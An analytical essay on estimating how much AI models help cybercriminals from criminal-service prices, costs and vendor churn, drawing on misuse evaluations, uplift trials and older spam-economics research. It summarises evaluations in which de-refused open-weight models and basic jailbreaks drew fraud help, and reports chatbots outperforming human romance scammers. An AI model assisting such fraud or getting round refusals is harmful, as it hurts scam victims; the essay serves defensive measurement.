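# Using criminal service prices to estimate how much AI models help attackers

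## AI uplift and the market for criminal services

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of parts of a crime, such as malware, hosting or attack capacity, to other criminals. Someone who wants to run a text-message scam, or lock a company's files and demand a ransom, can buy most of what the job needs, often from sellers who post their prices on forums for members to read. Some of the work these sellers charge for is writing, translation and programming, which AI models now do cheaply. Where sellers compete and a model takes over much of their work, one would expect prices to fall, although estimating the cost of a whole attack from the price of one service takes several further steps. If this expectation holds, criminal adverts could help measure how much AI helps attackers in practice, which has proved hard to measure in other ways.

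### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much an AI model increases what an attacker can do, or lowers the cost of doing it, compared with the tools available without the model. A scammer who asks a chatbot for a fake bank email gains only a minute or two if a search would have turned up an equally good one to copy. AI companies use a similar baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold, "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and objects that the company never specifies how much help counts as material. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can also be negative, as when a model's bad advice wastes an attacker's afternoon.

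Attack cost means everything an attacker spends on an attack, including purchased services and the attacker's own time. A fall in attack cost is one form of uplift, and it is easy to run it together with four others: more attackers, more attacks from each of them, a higher rate of success, and attacks of a kind that nobody could mount before. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, keep most of these apart. They model the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as a product,

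harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success,

and ask how each factor changes from a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Cost does not appear in the product. It works mainly through the first two factors, since a cheaper attack draws in newcomers and lets old hands try more often. Harm can therefore rise a good deal with no improvement in any single attack. Murray's team use the term "volume uplift" for a rise in the quantity of attacks, "efficacy uplift" for a better chance of success, and "target uplift" for the ability to reach larger or better defended victims. In seven of their nine scenarios total risk came out above the baseline, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. These are structured guesses, which human experts and simulated ones made from benchmark scores, and the team advises against using the exact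 numbers for decisions.

The factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that 1,000 attackers each make one attempt, with a 10% success rate, and that AI brings in another 1,000 who each make one attempt, with a 5% success rate. The average success rate drops from 10% to 7.5%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 100 to 150. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI had made attackers worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes this effect in its model of the most demanding intrusions, where it assumes that AI attracts less skilled attackers and that most of them fail.

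### One fraud and its suppliers

Text messages about unpaid road tolls are a common form of online fraud. The link leads to a copy of the toll operator's website, where the victim types in a card number. The fraudsters' software then tries to add the card to an Apple or Google wallet on a phone they hold. The bank sends the victim a one-time code to confirm the request, and the fake page prompts the victim for it. Once the victim enters the code, the criminals can use the phone to make purchases with the card.

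In November 2025 Google sued the unnamed people behind Lighthouse, a popular kit for running this scheme. Google alleges in its complaint, as reported by the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2025), that five groups divide the work. Developers supply the software and more than 600 page templates. Data brokers supply lists of people to target, and spammers supply the means of sending texts in bulk. A theft group turns the captured cards into money. Administrators run the Telegram channels where customers get support and recruits join.

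Some suppliers specialize in bulk sending. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly cybercrime report from the EU police agency Europol, describes seven Latvians arrested in October 2025 with at least 1,200 SIM boxes. A SIM box holds many SIM cards and can send messages or register accounts under all of their numbers. The group offered 40,000 cards for rent, and its service was used to create more than 49 million online accounts.

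AI probably affects some of these trades much more than others. A model can draft a template page, translate it and debug the code behind it. It helps little with running a rack of phones or carrying one into a shop to spend the money. Krebs on Security explains that the phone panels also need a live operator, because the victims' codes expire within minutes. If AI lowers costs along this chain, there is no reason to expect every price to fall together.

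### Where criminals trade

Forums are discussion boards where members build up reputations. Europol describes them as the entry point for aspiring cybercriminals, who find tutorials, recruiters and adverts for stolen data there. Darknet markets look more like ordinary online shops, with vendors and listings, but visitors reach them through anonymity software such as Tor. Sellers use messaging channels to deal directly with customers, and the Lighthouse support desk is a typical example. A single sale may involve all three, including an advert on a forum and haggling in a private chat.

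The list price is the price a vendor advertises. The transaction price, which is what a buyer pays, may be lower after a discount, and a researcher who reads only adverts won't see it.

Vendor churn, the rate at which sellers enter, leave and rename themselves in a market, is high. Police seizures cause some of it, and so does theft. Europol found that the average life of a criminal market shortened further in 2025, and that administrators increasingly plan "exit scams", in which they close the site without warning and keep users' money. Renaming makes vendors harder to count. Ford Merrill, a researcher at the security company SecAlliance, told Krebs on Security that the Lighthouse operators would probably abandon their channels for a while, perhaps change the name, and carry on. A simple count would then record one exit and one entry, even though little had changed.

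### What laboratories can measure

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Users usually access it through its developer's service, which lets the developer apply safeguards against misuse, namely refusals, monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run themselves. The developer then can't monitor or ban users, and a user with some skill can also train the model to stop refusing.

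*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models would help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Each test used twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages from planning the fraud to scaling it up. Another model graded the responses from 1 to 6 on how readily a criminal could use them. Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning material ready for use. For the two open-weight models that someone had trained to stop refusing, 22.5% of responses scored 4 or more. When the prompts hid their purpose behind an innocent story, the most helpful model was one of those two, a small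 Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the least helpful was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable.

The low scores are less reassuring than they look. The team tried only basic jailbreaks and tested only text conversation, on models that are now more than a year old. They also measured uplift against experts' estimates of what a web search would find, instead of running the searches. And the institute tested whether models give useful information, while a romance scam mostly needs labour to keep up months of friendly messages. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at four universities on that work, the long text courtship that leads up to a fake investment. Its results suggest that chatbots could carry out most of the con more effectively than human scammers. This is compatible with the low scores, because a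 model can replace a fraudster's staff even if it adds little to what the fraudster knows.

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring uplift, since it compares people who have a model with people who do not. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. They paired participants by experience, randomly chose one member of each pair to use an AI coding agent, and gave everyone eight hours on identical copies of a network. The assisted group averaged 15.3 valid findings and the unaided group 5.6, although the best individual score came from someone working without AI. Thirteen of the 20 assisted participants got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 unaided participants, and the same agent running alone did not get in.

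The assisted group spent 160 hours on 13 break-ins, or about 12 hours each, and the unaided group spent 160 hours on three, or about 53 hours each. These averages are crude, especially the second, which rests on only three successes. Even precise averages would describe volunteers on a practice network with no police to worry about. A criminal who wants access to a company can also buy it from an initial access broker, who breaks into organisations and sells the entry to others. If the broker charges less than 12 hours of the attacker's time is worth, buying access is cheaper than breaking in even with the model's help, so the 41 hours the model saves per break-in don't benefit that attacker.

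Experiments cannot settle whether criminals will adopt the tools at all. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives arguments on both sides. Attacks require stealth and discipline, so attackers may not want to rely on a system that fails unpredictably and costs money to run. But phishing kits were also unreliable at first, and they were still profitable at scale. The paper predicts that adoption will follow as running costs fall. That seems the more likely outcome, but checking the forecast means looking at what criminals buy and sell.

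### Why damage statistics are too coarse

Another approach is to measure victims' losses, which should rise if AI helps criminals a great deal. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime. Existing figures range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The report's own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes around $200 billion in individuals' direct losses, $200 billion in businesses' losses and clean-up costs, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. A 20% increase because of AI would therefore add $100 billion a year, a level of damage at which some AI companies' safety policies call for extra precautions. The report concludes that such an increase could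 not be detected directly in the data.

An estimate with a wide interval could still show changes over time if its error stayed constant, but here the error varies. The estimate for individuals starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 per person to six kinds of crime. Extending this to all kinds of crime means dividing by the six kinds' share of losses in complaints to the FBI, which was 30% in 2019 and 14% in 2024. Using 30% gives roughly the published worldwide figure of $200 billion, while using 14% gives more than $400 billion. Updating this one input for the changed mix of crimes therefore changes the estimate much more than a 20% AI effect would.

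The business figure also has a weakness. The UK government survey behind it recorded only the cost of each firm's worst incident, and Lukosiute and colleagues multiply that cost by three, on their own judgement, to account for the rest. Even perfect data on losses would not separate the help that AI gives attackers from the help it gives defenders. They therefore ask for other indicators, such as traces of AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour that fraud operations use. Records of criminal markets are evidence of this kind. They reflect attackers' activity more directly than a loss survey does and, unlike laboratory tests, they reflect choices that criminals make with their own money.

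### Prices, listings and vendor churn

Three signals in those records could respond to AI, and price is the most direct. If a model halves the time it takes to make a phishing kit, competition should lower the kit's price relative to services that AI hardly affects. But the price may also hold steady or rise because the kits have improved or more beginners want them, so a price series is hard to interpret without accounting for quality and demand.

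Listings show what is for sale and how much of it. New services may appear, and old ones may become scarcer because customers now do the job themselves with a model. In that case, the trade can shrink while the few remaining sellers keep their prices the same. Private use of a model produces no listing. Listing counts also jump for reasons unrelated to technology. The darknet market BlackOps opened in July 2025 with 41,942 items and had 63,979 by the end of November. Europol links this growth to users arriving from larger markets that had just shut.

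Vendor churn, the rate at which sellers enter and leave the market, can indicate whether AI models have reduced the skill needed to provide a service. If a service used to require rare expertise and a model now supplies part of it, new sellers should enter faster, and some established sellers who relied on the scarcity of that expertise should leave. Police raids also drive sellers out and bring in replacements, often within weeks, so analysts need to compare entries and exits with the dates of raids.

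## From the price of a service to the cost of an attack

An advert gives the price of one service, while an attack usually takes several services and some of the attacker's own work. Attack cost is the sum of all of these:

attack cost = (price₁ × quantity₁) + (price₂ × quantity₂) + … + (own hours × value of an hour)

An hour of the attacker's time is worth what they could have earned by spending it on something else. Nobody advertises that figure, so it is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

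To see how one price affects the total, write C for attack cost, and p and q for the price and quantity of one input. If the price changes by Δp and the attacker keeps buying the same quantities of everything, cost changes by q × Δp. Dividing by C and rearranging gives

ΔC / C = (p × q / C) × (Δp / p).

The first bracket is the input's cost share, which is its fraction of the attack's total cost. The second is the percentage change in the input's price. When several prices change at once, the percentage change in attack cost is the sum of the percentage price changes, each weighted by its input's cost share. The attacker's time also counts as an input.

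This rule works best for small price changes. Attackers adjust what they buy when prices move, but someone who already had the cheapest workable mix saves almost nothing by altering it slightly. After a large price change, a different mix may be much cheaper.

### An invented phishing campaign

The numbers in this example are made up. A fraudster buys hosting for a fake website, bulk sending, a ready-made phishing kit and the text of the messages, and also spends 20 hours of their own time, valued at $15 an hour. AI then cuts the price of the text to $5 and the fraudster's time to 10 hours.

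| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | $200 | $200 |
| Sending | $300 | $300 |
| Kit | $200 | $200 |
| Writing | $100 | $5 |
| Own time at $15 an hour | $300 | $150 |
| Total | $1,100 | $855 |

Cost falls by $245, or 22%. The price of writing has dropped by 95%, but writing made up only 9% of the cost, so it accounts for less than 9 of the 22 percentage points. Nearly 14 points come from the ten hours the fraudster no longer works, which have no market price. A researcher who tracked all four purchased inputs but not the fraudster's hours would see a fall from $800 to $705, or 12%, and would miss more than half of the saving.

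A price of $5 for the writing is realistic. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens of input and its smaller version at $0.75. A token is a piece of a word, and a million of them fill several long novels. The paper concludes that attackers can now study their targets and write tailored messages at very low marginal cost. Even if the writing were free, the invented fraudster would save only another 0.6%. Sending, hosting and the kit now make up 82% of the cost, so further savings have to come mainly from those three or from the ten remaining hours.

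The total also combines recurring and one-time costs. If the fraudster can reuse the hosting and the kit, a second campaign costs $700 without AI and $455 with it, a fall of 35%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) centers on this marginal attack, the next one somebody might launch, and argues that AI makes it cheaper partly by shortening the time an intruder needs inside a network to do serious damage. The marginal cost matters most to people already in the business, since a newcomer also has to pay for the kit.

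### Why a fixed basket misses substitution

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "basket of cyber goods", similar to the basket of goods that statistical offices price every month to measure inflation. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They then used breach records and experts' estimates of relative cost to find the phases that take attackers the most effort. They plan to measure how much a model lowers the cost of those phases. So far they have reported that one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges related to the phases. Converting that solve rate into a cost takes further assumptions.

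Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that this scheme counts a phase as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's estimated resources. The bought writing in the phishing example would fall just short of that share. Their own method puts more weight on the chance that each step succeeds, which they think may work for more kinds of risk than cost does.

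Rodriguez's team intend their basket to evolve, which it must do to capture savings from changes in what attackers buy. Suppose the fraudster stops buying the $200 kit and builds one with AI instead, for $20 in model fees and six more hours of work. Counting that time, the home-made kit costs $110, which brings the campaign down to $765, or 30% below the original $1,100. A fixed basket would still include the kit at $200 and show a fall of only 22%. For a given attack, any such error overstates the new cost, because the fraudster could have kept buying the old mix and switches only when the new one is cheaper. Updating the basket only partly corrects the error, since most of the replacement's cost is the fraudster's own time, which again has no advertised price.

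Attackers may also spend the saving on a better attack. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a simple model in which an attack's chance of success rises with the money spent on it, and argues that AI increases the gain from each extra dollar. For example, if a $1,100 campaign used to catch two victims and a $1,100 campaign with AI-tailored messages catches four, the cost per victim has halved from $550 to $275, although the cost of a campaign hasn't changed. Where attackers use AI in this way, cost per success is the better measure of uplift, and calculating it requires success rates as well as prices.

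### Markups and pass-through

A vendor's price is the vendor's cost plus a markup, and a vendor whose costs fall may keep the difference. Pass-through is the share of a change in the vendor's cost that reaches the price. Suppose a writer of scam messages charges $100 for a job that takes $60 worth of time, and AI reduces the $60 to $10. With full pass-through, the price drops by $50, to $50. With pass-through of one half, it drops by $25, to $75, and the writer's markup grows from $40 to $65.

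Many competing sellers with the same costs would tend towards full pass-through, because anyone who kept the saving would lose customers to a cheaper rival. A monopolist has no such rivals and may pass on only part of the saving. If sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $140, the monopolist's profit is proportional to (price − cost) × (140 − price), which is greatest when the price is halfway between cost and $140. If the cost falls from $60 to $10, the most profitable price falls from $100 to $75, so the pass-through is one half.

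Criminal markets probably lie somewhere in between. Buyers can easily compare adverts but can't easily check quality, so well-known sellers can charge more. Some trades also have barriers to entry that AI does little to remove. Affiliates carry out attacks with a ransomware group's software, and some of the experts Murray and colleagues brought together to discuss ransomware pointed out that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting accepted. The LockBit group asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Fees can also be slow to reflect costs because of how sellers set them. Ransomware operators often take about 20% of each ransom, and cheaper programming gives them no immediate reason to change the percentage.

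The buyer of the scam messages saves only the $25 price cut. The other $25 is also uplift, but the supplier keeps it. This extra profit should attract new vendors, whose competition then pushes the price down further. Prices may therefore take months to reflect the effect of a new model, and the arrival of new vendors could be an earlier sign of uplift than a price cut.

### Four ways for a price to move

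AI can change what buyers want as well as what sellers can offer. There are four basic cases, and each can also have causes unrelated to AI.

| Change | Price | Sales | How AI could cause it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers offer more | Falls | Rise | Vendors do the work faster with a model | Vendors move in from a market that has closed |
| Sellers offer less | Rises | Fall | Skilled vendors leave to run their own attacks | Police arrest vendors |
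| Buyers want more | Rises | Rise | Cheaper writing leads to more phishing, which needs more bulk sending | A new kind of fraud becomes popular |
| Buyers want less | Falls | Fall | Buyers do the work themselves with a model | Banks block the fraud that the service supports |

You can't tell from the price alone how AI has changed the market for a criminal service, because the price can fall by the same amount whether the trade grows or shrinks. Suppose writers of scam messages sell 50 jobs a week at $100 each, and whenever the price drops by $10, buyers want five more jobs and writers offer five fewer. If AI makes the writers faster, so that they offer 20 more jobs a week at any given price, the price falls to $80 and sales rise to 60 jobs. If AI instead lets customers write their own messages, so that they want 20 fewer jobs a week at any given price, the price also falls to $80, but sales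 fall to 40 jobs.

When both changes happen together, the price falls to $60 and sales stay at 50. If faster writers offer 20 more jobs and new fraudsters want 20 more, the price stays at $100 while sales rise to 70, so someone watching only the price would conclude that AI had no effect.

Even when the price falls, the size of the fall may be a poor guide to uplift. The customers who now write for themselves presumably find it cheaper than paying a writer, so the market price is a rough upper limit on what the work costs them, but their actual cost could be $70 or $5. The $20 price cut is only a side effect of these customers leaving, and it benefits those who still buy.

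AI can also raise the prices of complementary services, the ones that attackers use together, which further complicates the estimate. If cheap writing leads to many more phishing campaigns, and the supply of bulk sending grows slowly, the price of sending will rise. In the phishing example, an increase from $300 to $360 would shrink the overall saving from 22% to 17%. Part of the benefit of AI would then go to the owners of the sending equipment. The higher price would still be evidence that AI had made phishing more attractive, even though it makes each campaign more expensive.

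Sales figures would help distinguish these cases, but vendors have little reason to publish them. When designing a price index, researchers also have to rule out the causes in the last column, for example by comparing services that AI should affect with services that it shouldn't.

### From attack cost to harm

A cheaper attack is worth trying against more targets. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the condition for an attack on a defended target to pay:

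benefit of success × (1 − chance of being blocked) > cost.

If the phishing campaign brings in $2,200 unless someone blocks it, a campaign that costs $1,100 is profitable only when the chance of being blocked is below 50%. At a cost of $855, that limit rises to 61%. Targets between the two limits used to be safe because attacking them lost money, but attacking them is now profitable.

How many more attacks follow depends on how many people and targets were close to the limit. Murray's team define volume uplift as

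volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) / (attempts per attacker × attackers, at baseline).

One simple way to account for cost is to assume that volume uplift equals (old cost / new cost)ᵉ, where e measures how strongly attackers respond to cost. For the phishing campaign, old cost divided by new cost is 1.29, so attempts would rise by 29% if e is 1 and by 13% if e is 0.5. Estimating e requires counts of attacks as well as costs, so even complete price records would not be enough to estimate the rise in volume.

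Murray and colleagues used criminal prices to estimate one of their baselines, for a ransomware group of about ten people that attacks small and medium-sized firms. According to the security company Sekoia, renting a crypter, a tool that hides malware from antivirus software, cost $50 to $250 a month. Murray's team also assumed that code to exploit a software flaw could cost $10,000 to $50,000, although much of it is free. They concluded that hardware and software cost the group thousands of dollars a month, too little to limit how often it attacks.

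Labour limits how many attacks the group can attempt. Murray's team assumed that half of its attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten, for an average of 4.25 person-days. With six people working on live attacks, and a generous allowance for poor coordination, they estimated about 150 attempts a year. They then raised this to 200, with a range from 75 to 500, because estimates based on known victims were higher. If AI halved the days per attempt, the group could make roughly twice as many attempts without changing what it buys. As in the phishing example, the largest saving would be in time.

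Prices can still be used to check whether a model's numbers are consistent. The security company Trend Micro projected in 2021 that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month. Murray's team put the chance of technical success at about 10% and the chance that the victim then pays at about 30%, so 200 attempts a year would bring in six ransoms. At around $100,000 each, minus the operator's 20%, the group would earn $480,000 a year and spend $1.2 million, which no group could sustain. The $100,000 a month is the figure most likely to be wrong, since it may describe larger organisations, and Murray's team doubt how useful it is.

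Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in this one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray's team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different experts. The humans disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step succeeds, and the model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs. Cost mainly affects the number of attackers and attempts, so evidence from prices would be most useful where these estimates are weakest. The cost of entry, which includes deposits, kits and subscriptions, affects how many attackers there are, while the cost of each further attempt affects how often they try.

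*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies much the same product to ten types of attack and then calculates how much AI adds. Its baseline for phishing that leads to a stolen account is

80 million attempts × 10% × $10,000 = $80 billion a year.

The calculation assumes that AI adds 20% more phishing attempts, or 16 million, which succeed 12% of the time and cause another $19.2 billion of harm. Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. This assumes that the public could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, through an ordinary developer's service. The calculation leaves the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts unchanged. If existing attackers also used AI and succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

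Prices could inform the added volume more directly than any other input. The 20% is the paper's own assumption, and doubling it would double the $19.2 billion. Under the simple cost formula above, the invented 22% fall in cost would produce 20% more attempts if e were about 0.7. With real prices and estimates of attackers' time and of e, researchers could replace the assumption with a figure they can check. This would also matter for the total, because $49.65 billion of it comes from four kinds of common, relatively low-skilled attack.

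Estimating success rates requires other evidence. For two kinds of attack on large companies, the paper uses a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. The paper assumes the remaining success rates. Prices could at most help check these assumptions. Competition should push the price of access to a company's network towards the cost of one break-in attempt divided by its chance of success, so access prices should partly reflect how often break-ins succeed.

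Prices are a poor guide to the harm from each successful attack, because an attacker's income can be much smaller than the victim's loss. A company hit by ransomware has to rebuild its systems whether or not it pays the ransom. The paper's figures for harm per success have little independent support either, since the ten baselines were chosen to add up to the $500 billion estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues.

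The last input describes how access to the model affects harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that releasing a model's weights openly would double the added harm compared with a public service, and that safety filters would reduce the added harm from low-skilled attacks to 60% of what it would otherwise be. It gives no source for either number. The prices of resold accounts and jailbreaks would be useful here. If a fraudster can get around the filters for a few dollars, the filters are unlikely to prevent 40% of that harm.

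## How spam researchers traced costs and revenue

Adverts give the price of a criminal service, but not how much of it criminals sell or which of their supplies they would struggle to replace. From 2008, a group of researchers, many at the University of California, San Diego, found ways to learn both about the sale of pills, replica watches and pirated software through spam. Their figures are now out of date, but their methods could still work on other criminal businesses. Their main finding, that the trade depended on a handful of banks, helps show where cheaper text or code would make a difference.

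### From an email to a parcel

A value chain is the series of steps through which a business turns spending into income. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the spam trade's value chain from the email to the delivery of the goods.

In one of their examples, the Grum botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent an advert for Viagra on 27 October 2010. The advert linked to a domain name registered nine days earlier. A machine in China translated the name into a network address, and a server in Brazil at that address displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The checkout page came from a machine in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money through the Visa network, and ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

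Spammers usually worked as affiliates, advertising someone else's shop for a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale. The shop's operator, called an affiliate programme, supplied the web pages, took the card payments and arranged delivery.

Tracing the chain means finding out who supplies each step, how many other suppliers could do the same job, and how long it would take to switch to one of them.

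### Counting the buyers

The price of sending spam was easy to find, but nobody outside the trade knew the conversion rate, the share of messages that lead to a sale. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured it by infiltrating Storm, a working botnet.

Storm's operators sent instructions from a few master servers, and most of the infected computers collected them through other infected computers that acted as go-betweens. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, let them become go-betweens, and changed the web links in the instructions that passed through. Storm kept sending the same spam to the same people, but some of the links now led to a copy of the pharmacy that the researchers controlled. Visitors could fill a shopping basket there, but they got an error page when they tried to check out, before they could enter a name or card number. The researchers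 argued that this was ethical because nobody received more spam and some people received a less dangerous kind.

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the copied shop | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
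| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The visit count excludes the automated programs that security companies use to follow links in spam and inspect the sites. These programs made 87% of the page requests, so counting every request would have exaggerated human interest about eightfold.

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $140 a day for the 19 days on which Storm sent the campaign. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their machines handled 1.5% of the botnet. Scaling up to the whole botnet gives roughly $9,500 a day, or $3.5 million for a year of continuous sending.

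This extrapolation assumes that everyone who tried to check out would have paid, that the 1.5% was typical of the rest, and that sales would have continued at the same rate all year. It also rests on only 28 purchases, so chance alone could put the yearly figure between about $2.3 million and $5 million. The researchers warned others against using their conversion rates in any other context. Still, the estimate was enough to cast doubt on a widely quoted claim by an IBM employee that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day".

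The advertised price of sending spam was just under $80 per million messages. At that price the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, while an affiliate on a 50% commission would have earned less than $1,400. Sending would have had to be about 20 times cheaper for the campaign to be profitable. Since the spam kept coming, the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and that their main cost was their own labour, perhaps that of two or three good programmers. The target lists supported this, because the pharmacy campaign used almost the same mix of email providers as the campaigns that spread Storm itself, which only the owners had reason to run.

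### The banks behind the shops

*Spamalytics* covered one botnet and one pharmacy. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. The links came from seven outside feeds, some from anti-spam companies, and from captured bots the researchers ran in their laboratory. Automated browsers then visited enough sites to cover the domains in 98% of the links.

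Software grouped the pages with similar code, because shops in the same affiliate programme often shared a template even when their names differed. The researchers also wrote rules by hand to match pages to programmes, and checked samples by eye. They traced 69,002 domains to 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands.

No web page showed which bank was collecting the money, so the researchers made test purchases. They attempted 120 orders, each with a different prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 went through to payment. To limit the harm, the team bought only herbal and over-the-counter remedies from the pharmacies and paid no programme more than $277 in total.

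The researchers found only 13 banks across the 76 authorised orders. They then weighted each bank by how much spam advertised the shops that used it, and compared banking with the other inputs.

| Input | Largest suppliers in 2010 | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 a name in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the advertised domains | New servers on demand, from about $30 a month |
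| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Fees, days or weeks of delay, and money held back as security |

The bank shares depend on the assumption that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases, with two exceptions.

Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, but a spammer who lost one registrar could move to another the same day. Few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly handle such risky sales. The team kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks. Several moved to other banks on the original list, while three of the largest pharmacy programmes moved to a bank in Azerbaijan, the only new bank to appear.

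Losing an input costs a spam operation the price of replacing it plus the income lost in the meantime. These losses were small for a web server but could be large for a bank, even though customers never saw the bank and most anti-spam products dealt only with the email. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to a list of banks that served the shops advertised by spam. A few undercover purchases could update the list faster than the shops could open new accounts.

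### Estimating sales from order numbers

Test purchases can also reveal how much an online shop sells, because many shops number their orders in sequence. If a researcher's order on Monday is number 5,000 and another on Tuesday is number 5,600, the shop has taken about 600 orders in a day. In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues used such pairs of purchases to estimate sales at seven pharmacy programmes and three software programmes.

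The researchers first had to check that the order numbers counted orders. Two purchases a few seconds apart normally received consecutive numbers. RX-Promotion, a pharmacy programme, used only odd numbers, so the researchers halved its count. The numbers were often many hours ahead of or behind a steady trend, suggesting that they were not simply based on the time. Where shops accepted a different brand of card, purchases made with it fell into the same sequence.

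The seven pharmacy programmes took more than 82,000 orders a month in early 2011, and the three software programmes took more than 37,000. Repeated purchases also showed that RX-Promotion's orders fell by 41%, from 385 a day in 2010 to 227 in early 2011. Its advertised prices would not necessarily have reflected this drop.

Estimating revenue from orders was harder. GlavMed, another pharmacy programme, took about 17,900 orders a month. At the *Spamalytics* average of $100 per order, that would be $1.8 million a month. A more cautious average of $57, based on the cheapest version of each popular drug, gives $1.0 million.

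Kanich and colleagues checked their estimates against a leaked payment record. RX-Promotion had received $609,000 in 27 days of 2010, or about $58 for each estimated order, close to the $57 average order value from their cautious method. But they suspected that two errors had happened to cancel out, because order numbers include purchases that the card company later declines, and the cautious price was probably too low.

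### What the leaked accounts added

Much fuller records soon appeared because a feud between the owners of rival pharmacy programmes led to hacking and leaks. In *PharmaLeaks* (2012), McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed these records, which covered more than $185 million in sales by GlavMed, its sister programme SpamIt, and RX-Promotion. The journalist Brian Krebs, a co-author, wrote in a blog post also called *PharmaLeaks* (Krebs, 2012) that the databases "had fallen into my lap" because of the feud and that supplying them was his main contribution.

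Records stolen from criminals are hard to trust because an enemy could have altered them. To check the records, the researchers looked for their own test purchases from over the years and found every one, with the correct details. Wholesale forgery is therefore unlikely, though someone could still have changed selected entries.

The records show that true sales were between 8% and 35% lower than the order-number method implied, because some customers gave up, the shop rejected some orders as suspected fraud, and banks declined some payments. But the average order was worth $115 at GlavMed and $135 at SpamIt, more than the assumed $100, so the revenue estimates came within 6% and 13% of the true figures. Using the more cautious $57 would have given little more than half of GlavMed's revenue. A revenue estimate can therefore be close even when the order count and average order value behind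 it are wrong, which matters if researchers want to use either figure separately.

Returning customers brought in a surprisingly large share of revenue, 27% at GlavMed and 38% at SpamIt. Many buyers must therefore have been satisfied enough to order again. *Spamalytics* could not count repeat orders.

Recruitment adverts could show the commission on offer but not how much affiliates earned. The median affiliate at GlavMed made $292 a year, while the top five across the programmes each made more than $1 million in twelve months. The top 10% of affiliates generated 75–90% of sales. Affiliates could join easily but evidently found it hard to attract customers. A surge of new sellers in a criminal market may therefore add very little crime.

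The most useful records were RX-Promotion's monthly accounts for March to September 2010, when it took in $7.8 million.

| Use of the money | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Overheads, including 1.5% for domains and 0.8% for servers and hosting | 12.8% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

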